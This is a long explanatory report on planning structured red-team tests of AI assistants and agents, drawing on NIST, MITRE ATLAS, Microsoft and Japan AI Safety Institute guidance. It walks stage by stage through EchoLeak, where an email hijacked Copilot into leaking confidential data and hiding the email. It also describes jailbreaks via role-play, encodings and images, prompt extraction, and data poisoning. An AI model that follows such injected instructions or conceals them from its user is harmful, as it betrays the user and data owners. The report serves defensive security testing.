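# Structured red-teaming of AI systems: choosing realistic attack pathways and using published guidance

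## What structured red-teaming is

Structured red-teaming is planned adversarial testing of an AI system. Before the attacks begin, the team writes down a threat model (who the attacker is, what they want, and what access, knowledge and resources they have), the scope of the test, rules of engagement that limit what testers may do, and what counts as success. Afterwards, the team hands over records that let others repeat the attacks and fix the weaknesses.

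Suppose a company gives its staff an AI assistant that reads their documents and sends email for them, then pays a team to misuse it. The team might ask whether a stranger who knows only an employee's email address could get the payroll file from the assistant. To find out, the team writes an email as the stranger and sends it to the employee.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes a real case close to this one, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's mail and files. Researchers at Aim Security showed in January 2025 that one ordinary-looking email could carry instructions to Copilot. When an employee later asked Copilot a question, it took in the email along with internal files and put confidential details into a web address in its answer. The employee's software then contacted that address without a click, so the data could get out even though Copilot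 could not send email by itself. Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025, a month before it became public, and said there was no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

### From war games to chatbots

In 1812 the Prussian army adopted a tabletop war game in which blue pieces stood for its own forces and red pieces for the enemy. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the red team to that game. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) instead traces the colour to the Soviet Union, the presumed enemy in American exercises during the Cold War. In both accounts, some of an army's own people play the enemy to test its plans before a war. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency had such teams attack classified computer systems, and in the 1990s organisations hired "tiger teams" of experts for similar work.

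In cybersecurity, red-teaming still centres on imitating an enemy. The glossary of NIST, the US national standards institute, defines a *red team* as people authorised to emulate a potential adversary's attack on an organisation, to show what damage a successful attack does and which defences work.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) proposed applying red-teaming to AI but left open which skills an attacker of AI systems would need. According to Majumdar and colleagues, few people in AI outside military and security circles knew the term when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time. By October 2023, the term had broadened to cover any programme that lets users find out which prompts produce bad outputs, according to Axios' *What Biden's plan to rely on ethical hacking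 for AI safety leaves* (2023).

### Two official definitions

The broad usage entered US policy through the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an executive order of President Biden. It defined AI red-teaming as a "structured testing effort" to find weaknesses in an AI system, often under controlled conditions and with the developer. Executive Order 14148 revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025).

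The definition covered flaws such as discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour and risks of misuse. Dedicated red teams using adversarial methods would "most often" do the work, so a test without an attacker could also qualify. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy pointed this out at the time, and added that the definition was not limited to security.

The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) defines red-teaming as an evaluation method that checks, from an attacker's point of view, how well an organisation's countermeasures and its "response structure" for AI safety work. The guide covers about as broad a range of harms as the American order, since it includes fairness, privacy and transparency in AI safety as well as security.

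If a recruitment tool ranks women lower even when nobody is attacking it, a structured test for that bias counts as red-teaming under the American definition, but under the Japanese one it looks more like ordinary evaluation unless the tester asks how an attacker could cause the bias. When a company's security staff fail to notice that the assistant is leaking files, the Japanese definition covers the failure as one of "response structure". The American definition is about finding flaws in an AI system, and the order's list of the components of such a system includes software, hardware and tools but not people.

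Neither definition mentions a threat model or a criterion for success, although the Japanese guide calls for success criteria later. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) proposes that a team decide beforehand what it is testing, which threat model it assumes, which vulnerability it is looking for and how it will judge success. A team that skips these decisions may still find real weaknesses, but if it finds none, nobody can tell how much that result shows about the system's safety.

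### Benchmarks, penetration tests and public probing

A benchmark runs a fixed set of cases against every system and compares the scores. AgentDojo, a public benchmark from ETH Zurich, gives an AI agent (a system that uses tools to take actions, often over many steps) an ordinary task in a simulated setting and plants hostile instructions in the data the agent reads. CAISI, the US centre for AI testing and standards within NIST, ran it on an agent built on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red-teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model, using a random subset of the tasks in a simulated workplace. When they tested these attacks on the remaining tasks, the success rate rose to 81%.

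The benchmark correctly showed that this model resisted known attacks much better than the version before it, but it did not include the attack that somebody would devise after studying the model. The model is two years old and the workplace was simulated, so neither percentage applies to an assistant on sale today. The comparison is still valid because both tests used the same model and only the attacks changed.

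In a penetration test, security experts look for vulnerabilities in a computer system. Red-teaming starts from an adversary and works out what that adversary could exploit. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* draws the same contrast. In the Copilot case, a penetration tester might well have caught the last step of the attack, in which a trusted Microsoft service fetched an outside address on request, because this is a known type of web security flaw. But the first step was a polite message in plain English with no malware, which a tester who examines only conventional software would have no reason to try.

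Expertise in cybersecurity and expertise in AI red-teaming seem to sit in separate teams. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) draws on a review of 69 papers about cybersecurity red teams and 99 about AI red teams. None of the cybersecurity papers described a team exploiting an AI component, and none of the AI papers reported scanning the surrounding software or breaking into it by conventional means. Published papers are an imperfect guide to what commercial teams do. Any such separation matters, though, because a real attacker will exploit whichever weakness is easiest, and a team that knows only half the system cannot imitate that.

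In open-ended public probing, many people test a system without a common plan. This is good at finding tricks that no specialist thought of. For example, ChatGPT users shared a role-play prompt known as "DAN" that got past the content filters of the time. But the public cannot probe systems it has no access to, such as an assistant inside a company's mail system, and no one records the failed attempts. Organised competitions have set targets and rules, and CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes them as a valuable way to see how systems hold up under adversarial pressure.

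A structured red-teaming exercise has a budget and an end date, limits that real attackers may not have. The Japan AI Safety Institute therefore warns that real attacks may succeed even if every attack in the exercise fails. An attack that fails once may also work when repeated, because a language model can respond differently to identical inputs.

### The parts of a target system

Majumdar and colleagues argue that most AI red-teaming tests the model and neglects everything around it. The target system includes both, and its parts are easiest to see by following one request, such as an employee asking the assistant to find this week's messages from a supplier and draft a reply.

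The application first assembles a text. It begins with the system prompt, in which the developer states what the assistant is for and what it must not do. The employee's request comes next, followed by emails and documents that a search step has picked out as relevant, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The large language model receives all of this as one input, which causes much of the trouble. NIST's (2025) taxonomy of attacks notes that such models combine the channels for data and instructions, so nothing in the format forces a model to treat the supplier's email as data rather than as instructions.

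The model's output may be an answer or a call to a tool, such as the function that sends mail. The tool's result goes back into the model's input and the cycle repeats, which makes the assistant an agent. Filters screen the model's input or output, and many are themselves AI models. Copilot had one filter that looked for injected instructions and another that removed outside links, but the attack got past both. Permissions determine which files the system can open and which actions it can take without asking. Copilot could read whatever the employee could read, so a stranger who steered Copilot had access to the same information.

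Many companies rent their AI model from a provider and access it over the internet. The Japan AI Safety Institute stresses that a well-tested external model does not make the system around it secure. Conversely, Sinha and colleagues note that engineers can build a secure system from insecure components if the controls are right. For example, an assistant that follows instructions in a hostile email cannot leak the payroll file if it has no permission to open that file.

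### The basic classes of attack

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce output its safeguards are meant to prevent. Some jailbreaks exploit a conflict between the model's training to follow instructions and its training to refuse, for instance by assigning it a role. Others write the request in a form that the model can read but its safety training did not cover, such as a cipher or a less common language.

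In direct prompt injection, the user types instructions that override those of the application's developer. The user may want forbidden text, but if the model controls tools, they may also get it to run a database command that the developer never intended. Direct prompt injection overlaps with jailbreaking, since a jailbreak can also override the system instructions.

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in content that the system will read, such as a web page, a shared document or an email. The attacker doesn't need to log in, and the victim is often the legitimate user. CAISI calls this agent hijacking when it causes an agent to carry out a harmful task.

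Data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker plants material in the data a model learns from. The model may then behave normally until a certain trigger word appears. Red-teaming is poor at detecting this. The Japan AI Safety Institute acknowledges that testers are unlikely to find poisoned data unless they already have some clue about what is wrong with it.

Data extraction gets information out of the system from memorised training data, the system instructions or retrieved documents. It can be very simple. NIST cites research in which a small set of fixed queries recovered more than 60% of the hidden prompts for some combinations of model and dataset.

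### Black-box and white-box testing

Black-box testers know nothing beforehand about the inside of the system, gray-box testers know part of it, and white-box testers know it well. The Japan AI Safety Institute defines the inside as the system's internal structure, whereas NIST reserves "white-box" for full knowledge, including the model's weights (the numerical parameters it acquired in training). A company that rents its model can show testers its system instructions, filter rules and permissions, but may have no weights to show them. Its test would be white-box under the Japanese definition and gray-box under NIST's, so a test report should list what the testers saw.

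An attacker's knowledge is also separate from their access. An attacker may be able to query the model, change documents it will read, tamper with its training data or modify the model itself. The attacker in the Copilot case could only send email, not query Copilot.

A black-box test shows what an outsider might manage with no inside knowledge of the system. A white-box test usually finds more in the same number of days and makes causes easier to trace. Outsiders may discover the same weaknesses, because attackers can work out some attacks on models whose weights are public and then use them on closed ones. CAISI's new attacks, written for the simulated workplace, also worked in simulated travel, banking and chat settings, which suggests that attackers don't need much detail about their target. The kind of test a team needs depends on its threat model.

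### Guidance, standards and law

Whether anyone has to run such tests depends on whether guidance, a technical standard or a law calls for them. Guidance is advice that a company can ignore without breaking a rule. The Japan AI Safety Institute issued its guide in September 2024 and revises it as the field changes, and NIST describes its taxonomy as "voluntary guidance". A technical standard is a specification that a standards body adopts by an agreed procedure, often with requirements precise enough for an outsider to check. It is also voluntary unless a contract or a law requires it. Law creates duties that a regulator or a court can enforce. Material from one kind of document can be used in another. For example, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) intend the terms in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the full text of the NIST taxonomy, to inform later standards. A presidential order does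 not by itself create a duty for companies. The 2023 order directed NIST to write guidelines for red-teaming, and the AI safety order that President Trump signed in 2026 relies on voluntary cooperation from developers. According to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), the testing framework in the 2026 order expressly gives the government no authority to set up mandatory licensing.

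## How realistic attackers and attack pathways are chosen

There are far more ways to attack the company assistant than any team has time to try. A threat model narrows them down by specifying an attacker's aim and means, since most attacks make sense only for certain combinations of the two.

### The elements of a threat model

NIST sorts the goals of people who attack generative AI into four kinds: stopping others from using the system, making it work against its purpose, getting private information, and getting around the owner's restrictions on what it may produce. The goal determines where a test ends. An attacker who wants the payroll file has to get it out of the company, so the team must follow the data to an outside address. If the attacker only wants the assistant to give staff a false bank account number for a supplier, no data has to leave, and a filter that removes outside links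 would not stop the attack.

The attacker's access determines where the test begins. If the attacker is a stranger who can only send email, the team would start with instructions hidden in a message. A disgruntled clerk can type to the assistant directly, so the team would instead test whether it opens files that the clerk should not see.

The team also has to decide how much the attacker knows. NIST's main reason for testing with full knowledge is to see how a system holds up against the worst case. That is a good reason, but if an attack works only for someone who has read the system prompt, the team should either attribute it to an insider or show how an outsider would get the prompt.

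Lack of skill used to be a convenient reason to rule out an attacker. Fadilpašić (2026), in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*, describes a beginner who breached 14 companies while AI agents did the work. The beginner's inexperience still left holes in the operation, but anyone whose threat model assumes an unskilled attacker now has to state which AI tools that attacker can use.

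The attacker's budget matters most when a team is deciding whether to include gradient-based attacks, the kind researchers like best. In these attacks, the attacker uses the model's internals to compute how to change an input so that the output shifts in the desired direction. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* that such attacks take a lot of computation and typically need full access to the model, which most commercial systems don't give. A team can leave them out when imitating a petty scammer, but probably not when imitating a foreign intelligence service.

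The threat an attack poses also depends on how many times the attacker can try it. Suppose a hostile email works once in fifty tries. A team that sends one will probably see it fail and may dismiss the attack. But if each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of n tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is about 64% for fifty emails. An attacker with a staff directory can send fifty emails in a minute. The threat model should also state whether it assumes anybody would notice the first few failures.

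### Evidence that a pathway is realistic

The best evidence that an attack pathway is realistic is that somebody has already used it. Van Tuyl (2026), in *AI Red Teaming Still Comes Back to Identity, Access, and Attack Paths*, gives the example of Salesloft Drift, a chatbot connected to other business systems. Attackers broke into one environment, found credentials, stole the tokens that let the chatbot act in other services, and used them to reach sensitive data. The attack didn't start with an exploit specific to AI. Van Tuyl, who runs testing services at the security firm SpecterOps, mostly finds old mistakes of this kind, such as overly broad permissions. That experience comes from companies that build applications around somebody else's model, so it may be a poor guide for a laboratory testing a new model.

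Threat intelligence is information about what attackers are trying or preparing. Google's analysts searched an archive of the public web for pages with instructions aimed at AI agents. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the number of malicious ones rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. According to Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*, most of what Google found looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners and did not use the advanced methods in recent research. One page included instructions for an assistant to delete every file on its user's machine, but Google thought this was unlikely to work.

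This evidence is useful but has two large gaps. The analysts looked for known attacks, so they would have missed a new one, and a scan of public pages cannot detect attacks sent by email. The threat has also changed since February. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler found sites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments. A month later, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) described criminals developing tools for such attacks.

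Vulnerability reports document flaws that researchers have found in real products, such as the Copilot flaw EchoLeak. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) compares EchoLeak with ShadowLeak, a similar flaw that affected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. In both cases a single email carried the attacker's instructions, and the researchers reported that the ShadowLeak attack succeeded every time in repeated controlled tests. Such reports are strong evidence that a pathway works, but they give little evidence that anyone outside a laboratory is using it.

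### What catalogues offer and what they leave out

Few teams have the time to collect all this themselves, so they turn to catalogues. The best known is ATLAS, from the American non-profit MITRE. It lists tactics, which are the attacker's aims at each stage (getting in, for example), and the techniques used to achieve each one. MITRE modelled it on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on conventional computer systems. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) recommends using both. For example, a team might use ATLAS for the steps in which an attacker plants a document for an agent to retrieve and the agent misuses a tool to reach a database, then use ATT&CK for the steps of abusing stolen credentials and getting the data out.

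Since September 2025, ATLAS has also labelled techniques by the evidence behind them. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines a technique as "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system, and "realized" if a real attacker has used it in an incident. EchoLeak, which researchers discovered, would by itself count as "demonstrated".

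The NIST taxonomy classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage of the system's life at which they take place. A team with a written threat model can therefore look up which classes of attack fit it. Indirect prompt injection appears under availability, integrity and privacy, so a team that reports only that it "tested prompt injection" leaves unclear which harm it was looking for.

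Neither catalogue is complete. NIST describes its taxonomy as a starting point, drawn from a research literature of more than 11,000 papers since 2021, and leaves out conventional cyberattacks and flaws that cause problems without an attacker. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) lists five kinds of attack missing from ATLAS, including inferring a person's sensitive attributes from a model and corrupting a model through the computer's memory chips. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) finds gaps in ATLAS's coverage of harmful content, attacks that combine text with images or sound, and systems in which several agents work together. Cisco's criticism may now be partly out of date, because *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that a project with industry partners added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques,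 with a focus on agents and language models, and that ATLAS now has monthly releases.

Even a complete catalogue would leave out the facts that a particular test depends on. The entry for indirect prompt injection does not cover whether this company's assistant retrieves mail from outside, whether it needs approval before it sends anything, or whether the payroll file sits in a folder that every manager can open. Van Tuyl suggests starting from what identity the system has, what it can read, what it can do, and what happens when someone abuses that access, and the answers are in the company's own settings. A technique's place in the catalogue also does not indicate how often it is used, since a single incident is enough to make it "realized".

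### Microsoft's ontology and its lessons

Microsoft's AI red team uses what it calls an ontology, a fixed set of components for describing any attack. As Bullwinkel and colleagues set it out, the components are:

- the system under test;
- the actor whom the team imitates;
- the tactics, techniques and procedures, where a procedure is the exact steps needed to repeat the attack;
- the weakness that makes the attack possible;
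- the impact.

One example is an assistant that summarises email. The actor is a scammer who sends a message containing a hidden instruction for the assistant to show the user a malicious link. The weakness is that the model mixes instructions and data. The impact depends on the link, which might install malware or steal data.

The actor can be an ordinary user with no hostile intent. In one operation, the team asked an image generator for pictures of people such as "a secretary" and "a boss" without specifying gender, generated 50 images for each prompt, and recorded the gender of everyone shown. Bullwinkel and colleagues think that harmful content is probably worse when a user triggers it by accident than when an attacker works to get it. A team that lists only attackers in its threat model will not look for harm that ordinary users trigger by accident.

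Microsoft's team starts with impact, the last item in the ontology. It asks what damage the system could do where it is deployed, then works backwards to the ways someone might cause that damage. A trick that makes a model ignore its instructions may be a minor problem in a creative writing tool but disastrous in software that summarises patient records, and a team that started from the trick could not tell the two cases apart. For the payroll file, working backwards leads first to everyone who can open the file, then to the assistant, which reads with an employee's permissions, and then to anyone who can supply text that the assistant will read.

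Testers can rule out other pathways if they know what the model can do. Some attacks disguise a request in an encoding such as base64, which rewrites text as a string of letters and digits. A small model may not understand the encoding, so testing it this way would probably waste time. Capability can also create a weakness. In tests of Microsoft's Phi-3 models, the larger ones followed instructions better, which can make a model more susceptible to jailbreaks.

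Another lesson is to try simple attacks first. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite Apruzzese and colleagues' study of 100 phishing pages that had apparently evaded a machine-learning detector. The attackers had used methods such as cropping images and stretching logos. The Microsoft team similarly found that one model that read both text and images usually refused a forbidden request in writing but often complied when the words were part of a picture. In a video service, the team found an outdated file-processing component that let a malicious video reach internal resources.

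A simple attack can have several steps. In one operation, the team used prompts in a less common language to discover the names of internal functions, then planted instructions that made the system write a script calling those functions, and ran the script to extract private data. The team wrote all the prompts by hand.

Bullwinkel and colleagues explain that real attackers avoid resource-intensive methods because most models are easy to jailbreak. The advice to start with simple attacks therefore depends on how difficult the different methods are, which can change. Better defences would push attackers towards more difficult methods, while AI agents make some of those methods easier. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) proposes tracking this directly, by estimating how much AI reduces the resources an attacker needs for each phase of an attack. If simple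 attacks fail, a team still needs to try more difficult ones. In CAISI's AgentDojo test, the model that resisted most existing attacks was vulnerable to new ones written for it.

### EchoLeak stage by stage

EchoLeak is an example of a complete attack pathway. Reddy and Gujral's threat model for it includes an outsider who can only send email and a victim, an employee who has Copilot enabled and uses it at least occasionally.

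| Stage | What happened | What had to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | An outsider's email reached the employee's mailbox | The mail system accepted a plain message with no malware |
| Retrieval | Copilot took in the email while answering a question | Copilot searched outside mail together with internal files |
| Hijacking | Copilot followed the instructions in the email | The injection filter mistook them for ordinary business text |
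| Collection | Copilot picked out confidential details | Copilot could read whatever the employee could read |
| Exit | The employee's software sent the details to an outside address | The link filter missed the address and a trusted service passed the request on |

The email also told Copilot not to mention it, so the employee had no obvious reason to suspect anything.

A red team can use the right-hand column to check whether another system meets each condition. If one condition fails, so does this pathway, though some conditions are a matter of degree. For example, an earlier form of the attack needed the employee to click a link. That requirement makes a leak less likely but still possible, so a team that achieved only this form would still have a finding to report.

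The pathway also did not depend on one product's particular flaws. ShadowLeak again used an email to reach private data, but the research agent sent the data out from the provider's side, so the victim's own monitoring might have recorded nothing. A team preparing for an attack like ShadowLeak would have learned little from copying EchoLeak's exact tricks, but copying its stages would have shown the team what to test.

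### Copying known adversaries

In conventional security, teams often choose a pathway by adversary emulation, in which they study intelligence on a known attacker's methods and use the same methods against their own defences. Teams can draw on ATT&CK, which has entries for groups, campaigns and malicious software. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the October release added campaigns against American water utilities and an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure.

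Sinha and colleagues argue that AI red teams should adopt the same discipline. They say much AI red-teaming is done without a real attacker in mind. They cite critics who say jailbreak researchers leave the threat model implicit, pursue small gains in success rates, and ignore whether the attacker could have found the forbidden content through a web search. They recommend building profiles of likely attackers from threat intelligence and the system's own logs, updating these profiles often, and sticking closely to the resulting threat model.

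They also discuss the objection that AI differs so much from ordinary software that a cybersecurity framework would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field. They reply that attackers take the easiest route, whether it runs through the AI or the ordinary software. This seems right as an argument for testing the whole system, but it is much weaker as an argument for copying past attackers. If attackers take the easiest route, a red team should look for that route, which earlier attackers may not have found.

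Red teams have few documented attacks on AI systems to copy. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) extracted 26 documented attack scenarios from the ATLAS catalogue for 2016 to 2024. ATLAS had 33 case studies in September 2025, and a more recent count by EC-Council, a training organisation, puts the number at 57. The catalogue includes red-team demonstrations as well as real attacks, so there are even fewer real adversaries to copy.

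A team planning an exercise on Copilot in December 2024 would have left out prompt injection if it had only copied past attackers. According to Reddy and Gujral, nobody had yet confirmed a real breach through prompt injection. A month later, Aim Security had a working attack, EchoLeak. Researchers had already shown in 2023 that hidden text on a web page could make a chatbot override its rules, so a team that read the research would have had good reason to try prompt injection.

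The record can also be wrong about who attacks. Profiles of criminals and spies would not have included Alibaba Cloud, a large cloud provider. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that the company sent AI agents prompts seeking local data and the agents' operating instructions. The company treated this as part of its measures against abuse and says it will stop.

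Google's AI red team imitates attacks that threat intelligence teams see today and also prepares for new ones, partly because real attacks on AI have so far been rare (Fabian and Rosenblatt, 2026, *How Google Does It*). To keep the anticipated attacks realistic, the team compares the latest research with where Google is adding AI to its products, and sets aside attacks that are still too theoretical to carry out. Prompt injection, for example, has become more dangerous as agents have moved from answering questions to handling sensitive data and taking important actions.

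This seems the better policy, though it relies on people's judgement of which attacks are too theoretical, and in 2024 some of them might have dismissed EchoLeak on those grounds. It also suits Google, which can draw on its own threat intelligence analysts and on research from Google DeepMind. A smaller company could use the ATLAS labels as a rough substitute, treating "realized" techniques as observed attacks and choosing anticipated attacks from those marked "demonstrated" or "feasible". In a joint project, MITRE and its industry partners have begun writing playbooks for imitating attacks on AI systems, starting with prompt injection against company chatbots.

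The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Sinha and colleagues allow speculative threat models as long as they are comprehensive and grounded in reality, and Google starts every exercise by defining an attacker. It is still unclear how to divide a limited number of days between attacks that have a precedent and those that don't.

### Ranking the pathways

Sinha and colleagues advise teams to begin by estimating how valuable the AI system's assets are and how likely someone is to exploit them, and then to target the highest risks in the exercise. In the simplest version, the team multiplies likelihood by impact and divides by the number of days a test would take.

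The formula's inputs are less precise than they look. On the usual ten-point scale for the severity of software flaws, Microsoft gave EchoLeak 9.3 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 (high). Both rated it as requiring no privileges and no action from the user. Even if they had agreed on a score, it would describe the flaw in general, not what a particular company keeps in its mailboxes. NIST doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable, because that depends on the application. Someone at the company therefore has to judge how much a leaked payroll file would harm it.

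To estimate how likely a pathway is, a team can ask whether anyone has used it before, what resources the attacker would need, how many attempts the attacker gets, and whether the victim has to do anything. Rough categories usually convey the uncertainty in these estimates better than percentages do.

The time each test takes can change the order of testing. Suppose a team has ten days to test the company assistant. Checking whether it will give a junior clerk everyone's salaries takes an afternoon, so that comes first, even though a leak to a stranger would be worse. An email attack like EchoLeak might take four days to test, so it comes next. Poisoned training data at the model's provider could do more damage than either, but the team has no access to that data and little chance of detecting the problem from outside. It should ask the provider about the risk and list the pathway as untested.

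Some tests are worth more than their place in the list suggests because they cover a step that several pathways share. MITRE (2026) mapped attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can act without continuous human oversight, as a flow and looked for the chokepoint techniques that attackers rely on. In the company assistant, one chokepoint is probably the step where the model follows instructions in text it has retrieved. Attacks through an email, a shared document or a web page all depend on that step, so a defence that blocked it would weaken all three pathways.

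Ranking attacks by the effort needed to test them also biases a team toward testing the model alone. Sinha and colleagues observe that the available tools for AI red-teaming mostly target the model and ignore the software around it. A team can therefore run thousands of jailbreak prompts with little effort, while testing the whole chain from email to leaked file requires people and takes days. A team that estimates likelihood only from past incidents will score an unprecedented attack close to zero, so it makes sense to set aside a few of the ten days for such attacks before the ranking starts.

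## Turning a risk into an attack scenario

A pathway on a ranked list, such as "an outsider's email gets the payroll file out", is too vague to test until someone decides which copy of the system receives the email, who sends it and what counts as a leak. The Japan AI Safety Institute covers this work in steps 6 and 7 of its fifteen-step guide. In step 6, the team writes risk scenarios, which describe where in a system a threat could arise and what damage would follow. In step 7, it turns each one into one or more attack scenarios, which are plans that specify the environment, the access point and the combination of techniques.

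### From a system diagram to a risk scenario

The team begins by mapping the system's components and the information that flows between them, especially where the model's output goes. If an employee reads the output, an attacker who controls it can mislead that employee. If another program runs the output as a database query or an operating-system command, the attacker may be able to control that program too. When a system uses different models to write search queries, compose answers and inspect the results, the Institute advises mapping each model separately.

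Next, the team lists the information assets that each component holds and decides how strict the system has to be on each of seven safety concerns: toxic output, misinformation and manipulation, fairness, high-risk or unintended use, privacy, security, and robustness. For example, a system that handles no personal information doesn't need strict privacy protection.

These seven concerns do not cover everything that can go wrong with an agent. The July 2026 revision of the Japan AI Safety Institute's companion guide to safety evaluation, *AIセーフティに関する評価観点ガイド*, adds two concerns specific to agents: autonomous behaviour and interaction with the outside environment. Its sample checks include whether an agent sends harmful requests or leaks confidential information. A team testing an assistant that can send email should add both concerns to the seven.

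The team then writes the risk scenarios with people who know the system and the business. In the guide's example, a model generates operating-system commands that another system runs. The attack planner explains that a malicious prompt might let an attacker run any command. Data scientists and the IT and security departments work out what the attack would require and how far the damage could spread. In this case, the attack might destroy the whole system. An attack planner working alone would probably not know what a day's outage costs, so the system's managers, domain experts and risk managers translate the damage into lost sales, harm to the company's reputation and perhaps shareholder lawsuits.

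The group also describes the likely attackers and victims. In the Japan AI Safety Institute's sample worksheet, the possible attackers include employees about to leave and managers curious about other departments. The victims include staff in personnel and accounting.

To choose which risks to test, a team using the worksheet rates each risk's feasibility and impact from one to three and adds the two scores. Feasibility is high if the attack needs only common tools and no special knowledge, and low if it needs advanced expertise, a new technique, detailed knowledge of the system or special access. A total of five or six is high, three or four is medium, and two is low. This filter is crude because only one of the nine possible combinations comes out low. It also gives a high-impact attack that is hard to carry out the same score as a low-impact attack that is easy. The Institute offers the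 method only as an example, and a team may prefer another way of ranking.

### Choosing the environment, access point and sequence

An attack planner now works out what the team can test and where. The Japan AI Safety Institute suggests classifying every component as a commercial service, open-source software or in-house work. Testers can usually do only black-box testing on a commercial model, may get few logs and must follow the provider's limits on use. They can also do white-box testing on a component built in-house.

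The environment can be the live system, a staging copy that closely resembles it, or a development version. Testing the live system shows how the real defences respond but may slow the service. If the system learns from user inputs, hostile test inputs could also damage it, so the team has to know beforehand whether it can restore the original state. A copy avoids these problems, but its results may differ from those of the live system. The team can choose a different environment for each scenario, for example by running a black-box attack on the live system and a white-box attack on a development copy.

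The access point is where the attacker's material enters the system. It might be a chat window on the internet, a workstation in the office, or a database the model retrieves data from. Some are easy to overlook. For example, if a company regularly fine-tunes its model on data collected during use, an attacker who can add to that data can attack the model without interacting with it directly.

The planner designs the attack by looking at the defences in place, reported attacks and gaps that defenders often miss. The team then drops scenarios that don't fit the time and budget or that raise ethical, legal or social problems. It should still document any high-risk scenario it drops.

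### Three questions about an attack

For attacks that pass through a language model, the guide divides the sequence into three questions:

1. Can malicious input get past the checks in front of the model, or into the sources it consults?
2. Will the model produce harmful output?
3. Will that output get through later checks, and what damage will it do?

For the system that runs operating-system commands, the team first tests whether a malicious prompt reaches the model or whether an input filter stops it. Then it tests whether the model writes a command that the developers never intended. Finally, it tests whether the system runs the command and investigates the damage. If the attack fails, the team knows which defence stopped it, and can ask what would happen if that defence were missing.

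Sometimes the harmful material is already in the system's data. In another of the guide's examples, a model searches an organisation's database and reveals one member's confidential information to another. To answer the question about input, the team checks whether the database holds more information about members than it needs. A tester then poses as a member, asks for somebody else's details, and sees whether the answer gets through the output checks. For a model that gives unfair answers about certain groups, the team checks the training data for biased material.

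The three questions cover a single pass through a model, but an agent makes many passes, so a team testing an agent has to ask them again at each tool call. A document that looks harmless when the agent opens it may cause trouble only three calls later.

### The exercise on a retrieval-based system

The Japan AI Safety Institute tried out its own procedure for version 1.10 of the guide, published in March 2025. It chose a system that uses retrieval-augmented generation because Japanese companies are likely to adopt such systems. The final report, *AIセーフティに関するレッドチーミング手法ガイド* (2025), describes an employees-only chatbot that answers questions from a store of internal documents. The employees do security work for customers, and the assets to protect were company know-how and personal information.

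Before the attacks, the team assumed that someone had uploaded a confidential document by mistake and that an attacker had planted a contaminated document in the store. It set up these conditions so that attacks could succeed.

The safety levels reflected what the chatbot was for. Control of toxic output needed a high level because the chatbot had to answer security staff's legitimate questions about hacking while refusing requests for pornography or information on weapons of mass destruction. Fairness needed only a low level, since customers never saw the output directly.

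The team wrote seven risk scenarios:

- a malicious prompt gets around the chatbot's intended behaviour and leaks confidential information;
- somebody puts false data into the document store;
- an attacker overloads the service until it stops;
- improper input produces harmful answers;
- a user reads documents through the chatbot that they have no right to open;
- an administrator uploads a restricted document by mistake and users read it;
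- garbled or mistyped input makes the output unstable.

Each risk scenario led to three attack scenarios, one for each question, making 21 in all. For the malicious prompt, the team would try to get an encoded request past the input filter, make the model reveal confidential information, and disguise that information to get it past the output filter.

The team then set aside the scenario in which users read documents they were not authorized to open. According to the Japan AI Safety Institute's worksheet, the team reduced the feasibility rating to low because the environment did not manage access rights, and rated the overall risk medium to low. That makes sense for this chatbot, but the guide's sample scoring rates a risk with high impact and low feasibility as medium, which would have been enough to include the scenario.

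The team first tried about 10,000 inputs on the model alone. Testers can prepare such inputs without knowing the target, and the results show which techniques look promising. The team then attacked the whole system with 61 procedures written in advance, 12 modified during testing and 27 new ones. Seven of these 100 procedures succeeded or possibly succeeded: four prepared, one modified and two new. The Japan AI Safety Institute grouped these seven under three weaknesses.

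| Weakness | What worked | Impact | Likelihood | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Claiming a research purpose, posing as a security audit, or telling the model that its output format was wrong | Mostly high | Low | Medium |
| Poor filtering of confidential documents | Asking for documents by their confidentiality labels or unusual properties, or working up from a harmless summary | Medium | Medium | Medium |
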